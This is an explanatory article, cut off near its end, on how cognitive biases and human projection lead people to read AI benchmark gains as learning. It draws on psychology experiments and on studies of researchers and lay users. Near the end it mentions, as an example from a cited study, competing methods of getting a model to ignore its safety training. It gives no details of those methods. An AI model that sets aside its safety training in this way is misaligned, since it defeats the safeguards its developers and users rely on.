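# Cognitive bias in interpreting AI benchmark results: why researchers may read improvement as learning

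## What does a benchmark score measure, and how does learning differ from a better score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The tasks may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or software bugs to fix. Outside research, technology executives now tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

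A gain is any rise in a benchmark score, whatever its cause. Many readers take a gain to mean that the model has learned something, roughly as a pupil learns arithmetic, with a lasting change that also shows on problems the pupil never practised. They are often right, but scores also rise by luck, because the tester changed how the questions are asked, or because the test leaked into the training data. People do not always weigh these explanations evenly. Motivated reasoning (reasoning steered, usually without awareness, towards a conclusion one wants) can bias their judgement, and so can human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI.

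### How a benchmark produces a score

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern benchmark to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had funded many AI projects that delivered far less than they promised. In response, the agency began in the late 1980s to set concrete problems, publish data for building solutions, and judge the results on data that the builders had not seen. Such a benchmark has four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a well-known early benchmark, the problem is to identify the digit from 0 to 9 in a small grey image, and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so MNIST is no longer useful for telling which of two good models is better.

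The evaluation portion stays out of training because a model can do well on training problems by memorizing the answers. Suppose a programmer writes 1,000 addition problems with three-digit numbers, trains a model on 800 of them and keeps 200 aside. One model might store the 800 answers like a lookup table. It would score 100% on those problems and close to zero on the other 200. Another model might learn to carry digits from one column to the next, and solve 194 of the 200. Both would score very well on the training problems, so only the held-out problems can distinguish them.

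In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x_i$ a problem, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\ell$ a rule that gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error rate on a test set $D_e$ is the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),\, y_i)$$

For the model that can carry digits this comes to 6/200, or 3%. Those particular 200 sums matter less than the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over every problem the test might have drawn. A programmer could calculate it for three-digit sums by running them all, but not for photographs or legal questions, because nobody knows the exact distribution those problems come from, as the textbook chapter *Generalization* from Dive into Deep Learning points out. The score on the held-out items is an estimate of the expected error.

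According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is good if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough items. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, because some dependence between model and test may only widen the margin of error.

Independence can fail even if nobody trains on the test. If a developer tries fifty versions of a model on the test set and keeps the best, the winner is often one that did well by chance, and it will tend to do worse on future data. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, therefore tell students to make such choices on a separate portion of the data, the validation set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* suggests that ignoring this advice did less harm than one might expect in more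 than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle. Entrants repeatedly checked their progress against the same held-out data, yet their rankings largely survived a final test on data that the organisers used only once. Those entrants worked from a known training set, however. Language models train on huge collections of web text, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay warns that evaluators neither know nor control what a given model has seen. The weaker of two models may therefore score higher because its training included more material relevant to the test.

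Generalisation is success on new tasks, but the term means little unless we specify how new the tasks are. A model that adds unfamiliar three-digit numbers may still fail on four-digit numbers, or on the same sum inside a story about apples. Even slightly new data can change scores on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2019 project in which Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by following the original procedure. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

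### Learning and performance in people

Psychologists found a similar gap between scores and learning long before AI benchmarks existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as the relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support retention over time and transfer to new situations. Performance, which fluctuates, is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. Their review of research on memory and motor skills finds that performance during practice is often a poor guide to learning and can overstate or understate it.

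Learning can take place without showing in performance. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the goal each time, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made about as many errors as the unrewarded rats and appeared to be learning nothing. Once the food appeared, their errors immediately fell to about the level of the rats that had found food all along.

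An experiment on reading provides an example of the opposite case, in which practice improves performance but little of the improvement lasts. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 180 undergraduates learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read it for four five-minute periods. A second read it for three periods and then wrote down everything they could recall. A third read it for one period and then took three such recall tests, with no feedback. All the students then rated, from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage a week later. Half of each group took a final test after five minutes, and the other half took it after a week.

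| Practice | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week | Students' own forecast (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading periods | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Three reading periods, one recall test | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| One reading period, three recall tests | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

The five-minute scores favored rereading, but a week later the order had reversed, even though the rereaders had read the passage about 14 times and the students with three recall tests had read it only three or four times. The rereaders were also the most confident. Each combination of practice and delay had only 30 students, all from one university, but the gap between the top and bottom rows after a week was large (1.26 standard deviations), and a companion experiment with 120 students showed the same reversal.

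That experiment concerns retention, but the half of the definition more relevant to AI is transfer, which a later classroom trial tested. Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, gave two lecture sections of a physics course the same homework problems in different orders. One section practised one topic at a time while the other switched topics with every problem, and halfway through the course they swapped. In the second half, students who worked topic by topic got 76% of the homework right, against 67% for those with mixed problems. On a surprise test of new and harder problems, the topic-by-topic group averaged 27% and the mixed group 47%. Students still tended to believe that they learned more from the topic-by-topic homework. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* notes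 that mixed practice is not better in every study, so the trial only weakly supports a general rule about teaching, but it is good evidence that higher practice scores can accompany less learning.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A benchmark score also measures performance, meaning what a model did on one set of questions, in one format, on one occasion. Work on language models usually makes this distinction with a related pair of terms from linguistics, competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (its display under particular conditions). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the two ways they can differ with a student who cheats and passes, and a student who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Similarly, a model can pass without the ability if the test answers have leaked, and a model that cannot reply in the required format may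 still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the second case from a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs.

Training can also improve performance while leaving competence roughly the same. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared models before and after instruction tuning (extra training in following requests). The tuned models did better on language tasks, but a measure of their underlying linguistic competence hardly changed. A reader who saw only the task scores would have concluded that the tuning had taught the models grammar.

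The comparison is much weaker for memory. People forget over a week, but a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed does not, so testing it again a week later doesn't measure retention. Taking a test doesn't change such a model either, whereas recall tests helped Roediger and Karpicke's students remember. A model can forget only if its training continues. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022), a standard neural network reached 100% accuracy on two tasks when it trained on a mix of examples from both. When it trained on one task after the other, learning the second made it forget the first.

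The comparison with latent learning in rats holds only in part. The rats could use what they had learned about the maze once they had a reason to. *Latent learning* (2025) reports that AI models often fail to make flexible use of information that was irrelevant to the task when they encountered it in training. Giving the model the relevant past experience again helped, both in language tasks and in maze-like tasks modelled on the animal experiments. The paper also stresses that models do generalise beyond their training in other ways, so the result points to a difference in how stored information becomes usable and does not show that the models had stored nothing.

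Two more differences affect how far the psychology findings apply to AI. First, the closest machine equivalent of a homework score is accuracy on the training set, which developers have long known not to trust. A clean held-out test already requires some transfer, so it is better evidence of learning than a practice score. Second, the students misjudged their own memories, misled by the ease of rereading, while AI researchers judge a machine from the outside and often compare two separately built models instead of one learner before and after. The classroom findings are a reason to look for a similar mistake among researchers, but they don't show that researchers make it.

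### Four claims in "the model has learned"

Researchers who run experiments on people have a standard way to break a conclusion into separate claims, using four kinds of validity (statistical conclusion, internal, external and construct) from a textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to trials of how AI affects human users, and it adapts easily to benchmarks. "The model has learned" becomes four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: the score difference is real, training caused it, it extends to new problems, and it reflects the ability the benchmark is named for.

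On the addition benchmark, a model might solve 120 of 200 held-out problems, then 134 after another round of training. Its score would rise from 60% to 67%.

The difference could be due to chance. If the tester drew a new set of 200 problems for the second test, an unchanged model's score would differ by seven points or more, in either direction, about one time in seven. A larger test would make a chance difference of that size less likely.

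Even if the difference is real, training may not have caused it, because the tester may have changed something else. For example, the scoring program may have marked "The answer is 579" as wrong in the first run because it accepted only a bare number, and the prompt in the second run may have asked for one. The old model would also have scored higher with the new prompt. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. Here, poor elicitation in the first run made the baseline (the earlier score, against which the tester measures the gain) too low.

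Even if training raised the score, the model may not have improved on problems outside the test. The alternative explanation is contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data. If the fourteen extra sums the model got right were in the new training material, they are not evidence that it got better at addition. The scope of the claim also depends on which problems count as new, such as other three-digit sums, sums with longer numbers, or sums written in words.

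The remaining claim is that the benchmark measures the ability it is named after. The degree to which a test does this is called construct validity. It is in question because an ability such as reasoning is a construct, which nobody can measure directly as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a practical way to see the problem. If scores on a mathematics benchmark track scores on history trivia as closely as they track scores on another mathematics benchmark, there is little reason to say that the benchmark measures mathematics in particular. A better score may instead reflect a narrower skill than the name suggests. If the programmer had called the 1,000 sums a test of "mathematical reasoning", a model could make a real, trained and general improvement by getting better at carrying digits. A reader who trusted the name would be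 right that the model had learned something, but would mistake that skill for mathematical reasoning.

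## Which biases shape how people judge ability from results?

Someone who sees a score rise could check each of the four claims behind "the model has learned" by rerunning the test to rule out chance, giving the old model the new prompt, searching the training data for test items and writing fresh problems. Few people do all of that for every result. They run the checks that seem worth the effort and rely on what they already believe for the rest. Some of the biases that affect their judgment come from their hopes and earlier beliefs, and would affect how they read a drug trial just as much. Others are specific to AI, and come from treating a model like a person, whose success on one task is a guide to success on others.

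### Hopes and earlier beliefs

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence for what one already believes. A researcher who expects a training method to fail, for example, may overlook signs that it works, even if they would like it to succeed. Motivated reasoning depends instead on what a person wants to be true. A researcher who has spent a year on the method may explain away signs that it failed, even if they privately thought it was unlikely to work. People often expect what they hope for, so the two biases are hard to separate in practice.

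The standard account of motivated reasoning is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda distinguished wanting to reach the right answer, whatever it is, from wanting to reach a particular answer. People who want a particular answer still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept that answer only if they can find enough support for it. But as they build that case, their wish biases which memories they search, which rules of inference they apply and how hard they look for faults. Each step feels like ordinary reasoning, so they think they have been objective.

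In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who were not at risk, heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the disease as serious. Everyone had read the same text, and heavy caffeine users are unlikely to have known more medicine only if they were women, so the women's personal stake is the most natural explanation.

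If Kunda is right, hopes matter most where the evidence allows several readings, as it usually does with a benchmark gain.

The best-known experiment on mixed evidence is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They had 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, read about two invented studies. One study found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The experimenters varied which design went with which finding. Students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better and found faults in whichever design had produced the unwelcome answer. Afterwards, supporters reported being more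 supportive than before, and opponents reported being more opposed.

The last result is weaker than it sounds because the students estimated how much their own attitudes had changed. The uneven ratings of the two studies are stronger evidence, but there is a serious objection to calling them a bias.

### When doubt is reasonable

A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to be a mistake. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that a training method improves a model. Four experiments in five are sound and give the right answer, and the fifth contains a bug that makes its answer positive or negative at random. If an experiment finds no improvement, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a bug as

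$$P(\text{bug}\mid\text{negative}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.10}{0.18} \approx 56\%$$

After a positive result, the same calculation gives 0.10/0.82, or about 12%. Even a researcher with no preference for either result would be right to suspect a bug far more often after a negative one. The students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment may have been doing something similar when they gave a lower rating to the study that contradicted their views.

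This argument does not justify becoming more confident after mixed evidence. In the example, the negative result should still reduce the researcher's confidence from 90% to 50%. A positive result should raise it to nearly 99%, and one of each should leave it at 90%. Lord and his colleagues similarly accepted that people should interpret new evidence in light of what they know. But they thought it was a mistake to discount a study because it conflicted with a belief and then treat the discounted evidence as further support for that belief.

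Ratings of a study's quality alone therefore cannot show whether someone is reasoning badly. Researchers can vary what people have at stake while keeping their knowledge roughly equal, as the caffeine experiment did, or ask a question whose correct answer does not depend on what people believe. A person's opinion of AI may affect whether they trust figures about an AI system, but it should not affect what they think the figures show.

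Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used this second approach in two online experiments, with plans registered in advance. The participants, who were German citizens rather than specialists, interpreted statistical evidence about how well an AI system performed in one of three policy areas: allocating parking permits, approving self-driving cars as safe, or predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. People's general attitudes towards AI substantially biased their reading in all three areas, while their views on how far the state should regulate AI did so only in some.

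Attitudes towards AI mix feelings, such as excitement or discomfort, with beliefs about whether the technology is useful or prone to error, so the experiments do not cleanly separate wanting a conclusion from expecting it. They are still better evidence of a bias than uneven quality ratings are, because a strong opinion about AI is no reason to misread a statistic. Under the mechanism that Hemesath and Tepe propose, hostility to AI can distort the reading of a good result, just as enthusiasm can distort the reading of a poor one.

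### Checking disappointing results harder

Researchers can bias their results by investigating disappointing scores more than good ones, even when their suspicion is reasonable. Suppose twenty of a team's benchmark runs contain bugs, ten that raise the score and ten that lower it. The team investigates the disappointing scores and fixes eight of the bugs that lowered them, but happens to find and fix only two of the bugs that raised scores. Ten bugs remain, and eight of them make the model look better than it is, even though nobody on the team was dishonest.

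In the addition benchmark from the previous section, for example, if the score falls from 60% to 53%, the programmer will probably read through the wrong answers and discover that the scoring program rejects "The answer is 579". If the score rises to 67%, there seems to be nothing to investigate, so the programmer may never notice that the whole gain came from the new prompt, which asks for a bare number.

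Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested whether people check their work this unevenly. Their 1,036 participants were applicants for research positions at the World Bank, who analysed data as part of recruitment. The applicants first read about six real trials of teaching matched to pupils' level, all of which had found positive effects, and then estimated the effect in data from a fictional trial of the same kind. In these data, 99 marked a missing test score, as stated in the accompanying notes.

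An applicant who overlooked the note and treated the 99s as real scores found a clear effect, although the correct answer for everyone was roughly zero. Half the applicants were randomly given data in which this mistake first produced a positive effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, in line with the earlier trials. For the other half, it first produced a negative effect of about 0.16 standard deviations.

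The main analysis covered 788 applicants who had already shown they could run a basic regression. Only 7.8% of those who got the expected result noticed the problem with the 99s. Getting the unexpected result raised the detection rate by about 1.4 percentage points, or nearly a fifth.

This evidence is modest. The comparison Ferman and Finamor planned in advance gave a similar estimate of about 1.0 point, but it was so imprecise that it could easily have been chance (p = 0.61). The more precise estimate also uses a later question, which they decided to include only after collecting the data, and even then the result is borderline (p = 0.051). Stronger programmers did not seem less affected than weaker ones, though the subgroups were too small to conclude much from. More than 90% of applicants missed the error, whichever result they got.

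The experiment also concerned results applicants did not expect, and they had no particular reason to want the fictional teaching programme to work. Ferman and Finamor suggest that people may also check favourable results less, but they did not test this. Someone evaluating a model they built usually has both expectations and hopes about the result, and the experiment provides evidence only about the effect of expectations.

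### Research teams with the same data

Anyone who compares two AI models must choose the benchmark, the prompts, the number of attempts and how to handle unfinished answers. Several choices may be defensible and still give different gains. If researchers stop looking when they reach a result they like, their preferences can shape that result even if they make no errors.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) looks for this effect in social science. It reanalyses an experiment in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers stated whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

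Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams against it. Adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, the difference was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. Five decisions, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration as a share of the population or as a yearly flow, accounted for about two-thirds of that difference. Other participants reviewed the teams' methods without seeing the results, and gave lower marks on average to teams at both ends of the political range than to moderate ones.

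Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the published numbers but argue that these depend on a coding error. They say the way Borjas and Breznau coded some variables effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. When they restored those estimates, the link between ideology and results was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured and weighted the results as an earlier paper on the same data had.

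Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that nothing in the comment required them to change their conclusions. They ran 883 versions of their own regressions and found an effect in 88% of them, using a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.10). Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found no effect in 81, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which supports their position.

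Several undisputed facts about the data favour caution. The raw differences between the groups of teams were small, and a clear effect appears only after adjustment for the researchers' disciplines. Only nine teams opposed immigration. Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory, and it could not have established cause and effect, because researchers cannot assign political views at random. The original study of these teams, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, concluded that prior beliefs barely predicted the results, and that more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after its organisers had catalogued the teams' decisions.

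The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that competent analysts can reach very different answers from the same data, but only weak evidence that their politics determine which answers they reach. It is still relevant to benchmarks because it shows how much analysts' preferences could affect their conclusions, even if this dataset cannot show that they did.

Evidence from peer review is cleaner, because experimenters can change a study's conclusion while keeping everything else the same. Borjas and Breznau describe an older experiment in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning reviewers rated the version that favoured the activists significantly higher. In a more recent experiment, Norwegian researchers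 judged the design of a fictitious study to be better if its conclusion had left-liberal implications. Trained researchers can therefore judge the same methods differently depending on the conclusion. The Bayesian objection applies here too, since the reviewers may have found the conclusion they liked more plausible.

### Judging AI as if it were a person

A teacher learns about a pupil from which questions the pupil gets right as well as from how many. Suppose a strong pupil answers 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while a weak pupil answers 90% and 10% correctly. The strong pupil is six times as likely to get a hard question right, but only slightly more likely to get an easy one right. The weak pupil is five times as likely to get an easy question wrong, but only about twice as likely to get a hard one wrong. In this example, the teacher can best tell the two pupils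 apart from correct answers to hard questions and mistakes on easy ones.

These inferences work because questions that are hard for one pupil are usually hard for another. They can go wrong for an AI model, which may find different things hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, express human projection as a formula. In their model, the difficulty that a person believes a task has for an AI is

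$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

where $\delta_H$ is the task's difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is its true difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Someone with $\lambda = 1$ assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which the two kinds of difficulty differed. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, with an average of about 41 answers per problem. They then gave every problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success was unrelated to human difficulty. It failed about a fifth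 of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

Another 911 adults from an online research platform estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, with small payments for accuracy. They tried each problem themselves first and weren't told how hard other people had found it, but their estimates still followed human difficulty. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% of the hardest, which was too low. Their estimates fell by about a third of a percentage point for each extra point of human difficulty, compared with about two-thirds of a point in a separate group of 222 people who made predictions about a randomly chosen person.

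The participants also learned from examples as the teacher would. They raised their estimate for another problem more after seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that was hard for people than after seeing it solve an easy one. They lowered their estimate more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, although this effect was about half as strong.

These people may have been reasonable. For someone who knows little about AI, how hard a task is for humans is a sensible first guess at how hard it is for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this projection can come from limited information and need not be a simple bias. A better test for bias is whether people stop projecting once they have seen how the AI performs.

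A second experiment gave participants that chance. For each of 60 problems, half easy for people and half hard, they chose whether to delegate it to a person or to the AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. Someone who thinks in terms of a single ability will find this policy strange, because they would expect an AI that beats people at high-school mathematics to beat them at grade-school mathematics too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, a person who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI never settles on using it for just one of the two types.

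They also varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants saw "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo, whose example answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Others read about a "black box", described without any comparison to a person. At the end, everyone chose who should handle a final set of problems of each type.

| Presentation of the AI | Participants | Chose the AI for everything | Chose the AI for the hard problems only |
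|---|---|---|---|
| "Morgan" | 59 | 34% | 55% |
| "Black box" | 58 | 15% | 73% |

Choosing the AI for everything lowered accuracy on the easy problems by 12 percentage points. The share of people who did this fell by more than half when the AI was presented as a black box and looked less human. The groups were small, but an earlier sample of 309 people also chose the AI for everything less often with the black box. That sample did not make the best choice more often, which Dreyfuss and Raux attribute to participants misjudging which set of problems was harder for people. They labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The black-box description also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but this did not explain the whole drop in choosing it for everything.

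The model in these experiments is now old, but that matters little for the finding about people, because they were making predictions about that same model. Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that AI success is unrelated to human difficulty in general. With a newer model, projection would cause small errors if the same tasks were hard for that model and for people, and large errors if they were not.

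In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux extended the idea from difficulty to the kind of mistake an AI makes. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges with a chatbot that answers parenting questions. Each parent saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. For half the parents, the useless answers were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. For the other half, they were stranger, such as a discussion of baby food brands. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

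Strange mistakes reduced confidence in the chatbot much more than humanlike ones did. Of the parents who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen humanlike mistakes. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so projection led some people to reject a useful system. In the earlier experiment, people made the opposite error by trusting an AI with work they would have done better themselves.

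### How far people generalise from one answer

Readers of benchmark results also have to judge how well a model that succeeds on one task will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements from lay people online. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two sets of benchmarks, including all 57 subjects of MMLU.

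For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's minds about the second, so people do not generally conclude from one good answer that a model can do everything. When they did generalise, a fairly small language model could predict the pattern from the text of the questions. For example, success in college physics may raise expectations for elementary mathematics but not for Japanese literature. Dreyfuss and Raux think this fits their account, because people see some abilities as related and others as separate.

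Vafa and colleagues use an example to show how such inferences can make a better model worse in practice. One model can do all arithmetic and nothing else. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will assume it can do single-variable problems too. If the user then gives it equal numbers of all three types of question, it will get a third of them wrong. The first model will make no mistakes, because the user trusts it only with arithmetic.

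Something similar may happen with real models. Vafa and colleagues used their survey data to predict which questions people would give to each model. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose for them, because a short interaction made people overconfident. This result depends on a statistical model of human judgement, as nobody in the survey deployed an AI.

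People may project their preferences onto AI, as well as their difficulties. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### A test that did not find the expected effect

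If people project human difficulty onto AI, they should be less willing to use an AI that fails at easy things than one that fails at hard things. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults, again lay people. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of varying complexity. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

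More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It made little difference whether the errors were on easy diagrams (an average bid of 23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.161).

This counts against a strong version of human projection, in which any failure at an easy task ruins confidence in an AI, but less against a weaker version. The experiment was designed to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI performance more than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036), even though their bids hardly changed. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors also bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. This subgroup analysis was exploratory, so a new experiment would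 need to confirm the result.

Two features of the design may also explain the difference from Dreyfuss and Raux's results. First, the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, so participants could easily see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors as long as it is clear. Second, the experiment varied only failures. In Dreyfuss and Raux's work on mathematics, task difficulty had a stronger effect after successes than after failures. People who read about a benchmark gain mostly learn about successes, where the evidence for projection is better.

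The experiments on mathematics, parenting advice and diagrams, and the survey by Vafa and colleagues, all studied the judgements of lay people. Many of them knew little about how language models work, so AI researchers might well do better. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about artificial general intelligence, argues that the pressures to see AI as human-like affect experts too, but this argument is based on psychological theory, not on measurements of how experts judge results.

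### Names that suggest an ability

The name of a benchmark can encourage people to read an ability into a model before they have seen its score. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about a similar habit among programmers in his essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A programmer might call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assume that it understood something. McDermott called such labels wishful mnemonics. He proposed replacing them with meaningless ones such as "G0034" to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the code did what the old name described.

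In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell applied this criticism to benchmarks, including those with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names. When a model beats the human score on such a test, headlines may announce that computers now read better than people, although the test covers only a narrow part of what people mean by reading. Mitchell also lists human projection, under another name, as a separate fallacy.

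The two mistakes reinforce each other. People who do well on a reasoning test can usually follow an argument in a newspaper or notice a contradiction in a contract, so the word "reasoning" brings those abilities to mind. A reader may then think a model has improved somewhat at all of them when it has only become better at carrying digits in arithmetic.

Dreyfuss and Raux's comparison of "Morgan" with a "black box" is close to the experiment McDermott had in mind, and it suggests that presentation can change how people judge an AI's abilities. But it changed the name, logo, typing effect and wording at once, so it cannot show how much the name contributed. It also did not test the name of a benchmark. McDermott and Mitchell's warning about names is therefore plausible, but it rests more on examples than on experiments.

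## What evidence is there that AI researchers misjudge results?

AI researchers have more at stake than the lay people in the experiments on human projection, because a good result can bring them a publication, a grant or a successful product. Several studies have compared what researchers believed about the fate of papers, the outcome of experiments or the usefulness of AI tools with what actually happened. Judging these things is related to interpreting a benchmark gain, but it is not the same task.

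### Forecasts about their own papers

The largest of these studies comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who submitted papers in 2021, taken after the deadline but before any reviews came back. Authors estimated the probability that the conference would accept each of their papers. The question included the acceptance rate over the previous four years, which was about 21%.

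The median answer was a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers. The average forecast of a large group should be close to the share of papers accepted, even though any one author may have good reasons to expect better odds. The average forecast was 67.7%, and more than one in twenty answers were 100%.

Forecasts of up to 35% matched the real acceptance rates quite well, but above that level, higher forecasts were not associated with higher acceptance rates. An author who forecast a 90% chance of acceptance had roughly the same chance as one who forecast 50%.

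Rastogi and colleagues measured the errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who knew nothing about the papers would score about 0.19 by always answering 25%, and 0.25 by always answering 50%. Authors senior enough to be invited as reviewers scored 0.36, and those invited to oversee the reviewers scored 0.33. Both groups did worse than someone who always answered 50% would have.

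Only about 27% of the possible responses came in, and optimists may have been more likely to answer. However, the conference accepted 27% of respondents' papers, close to the overall rate. Some authors may also have exaggerated in case reviewers saw their answers, although the organisers had promised to keep them confidential.

A bigger problem is that the authors were predicting a committee's decision rather than judging their own results. In a separate experiment at the same conference, two committees independently reviewed the same papers and reached different decisions on 23% of them. Authors who know that reviewing is this noisy should still keep their forecasts closer to the usual acceptance rate, but they could judge their research correctly and overrate the reviewers' ability to recognise its merits. There is also no agreed standard of merit to check the authors against. When two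 co-authors each ranked the same pair of joint papers by scientific contribution, they disagreed about a third of the time. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers overestimate their papers' chances of acceptance, but much weaker evidence that they misread their results.

### Predicting which idea will work

Benchmark scores provide a firmer standard than a committee's decision. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and removed the results. It then asked which idea had won on more of the paper's benchmarks.

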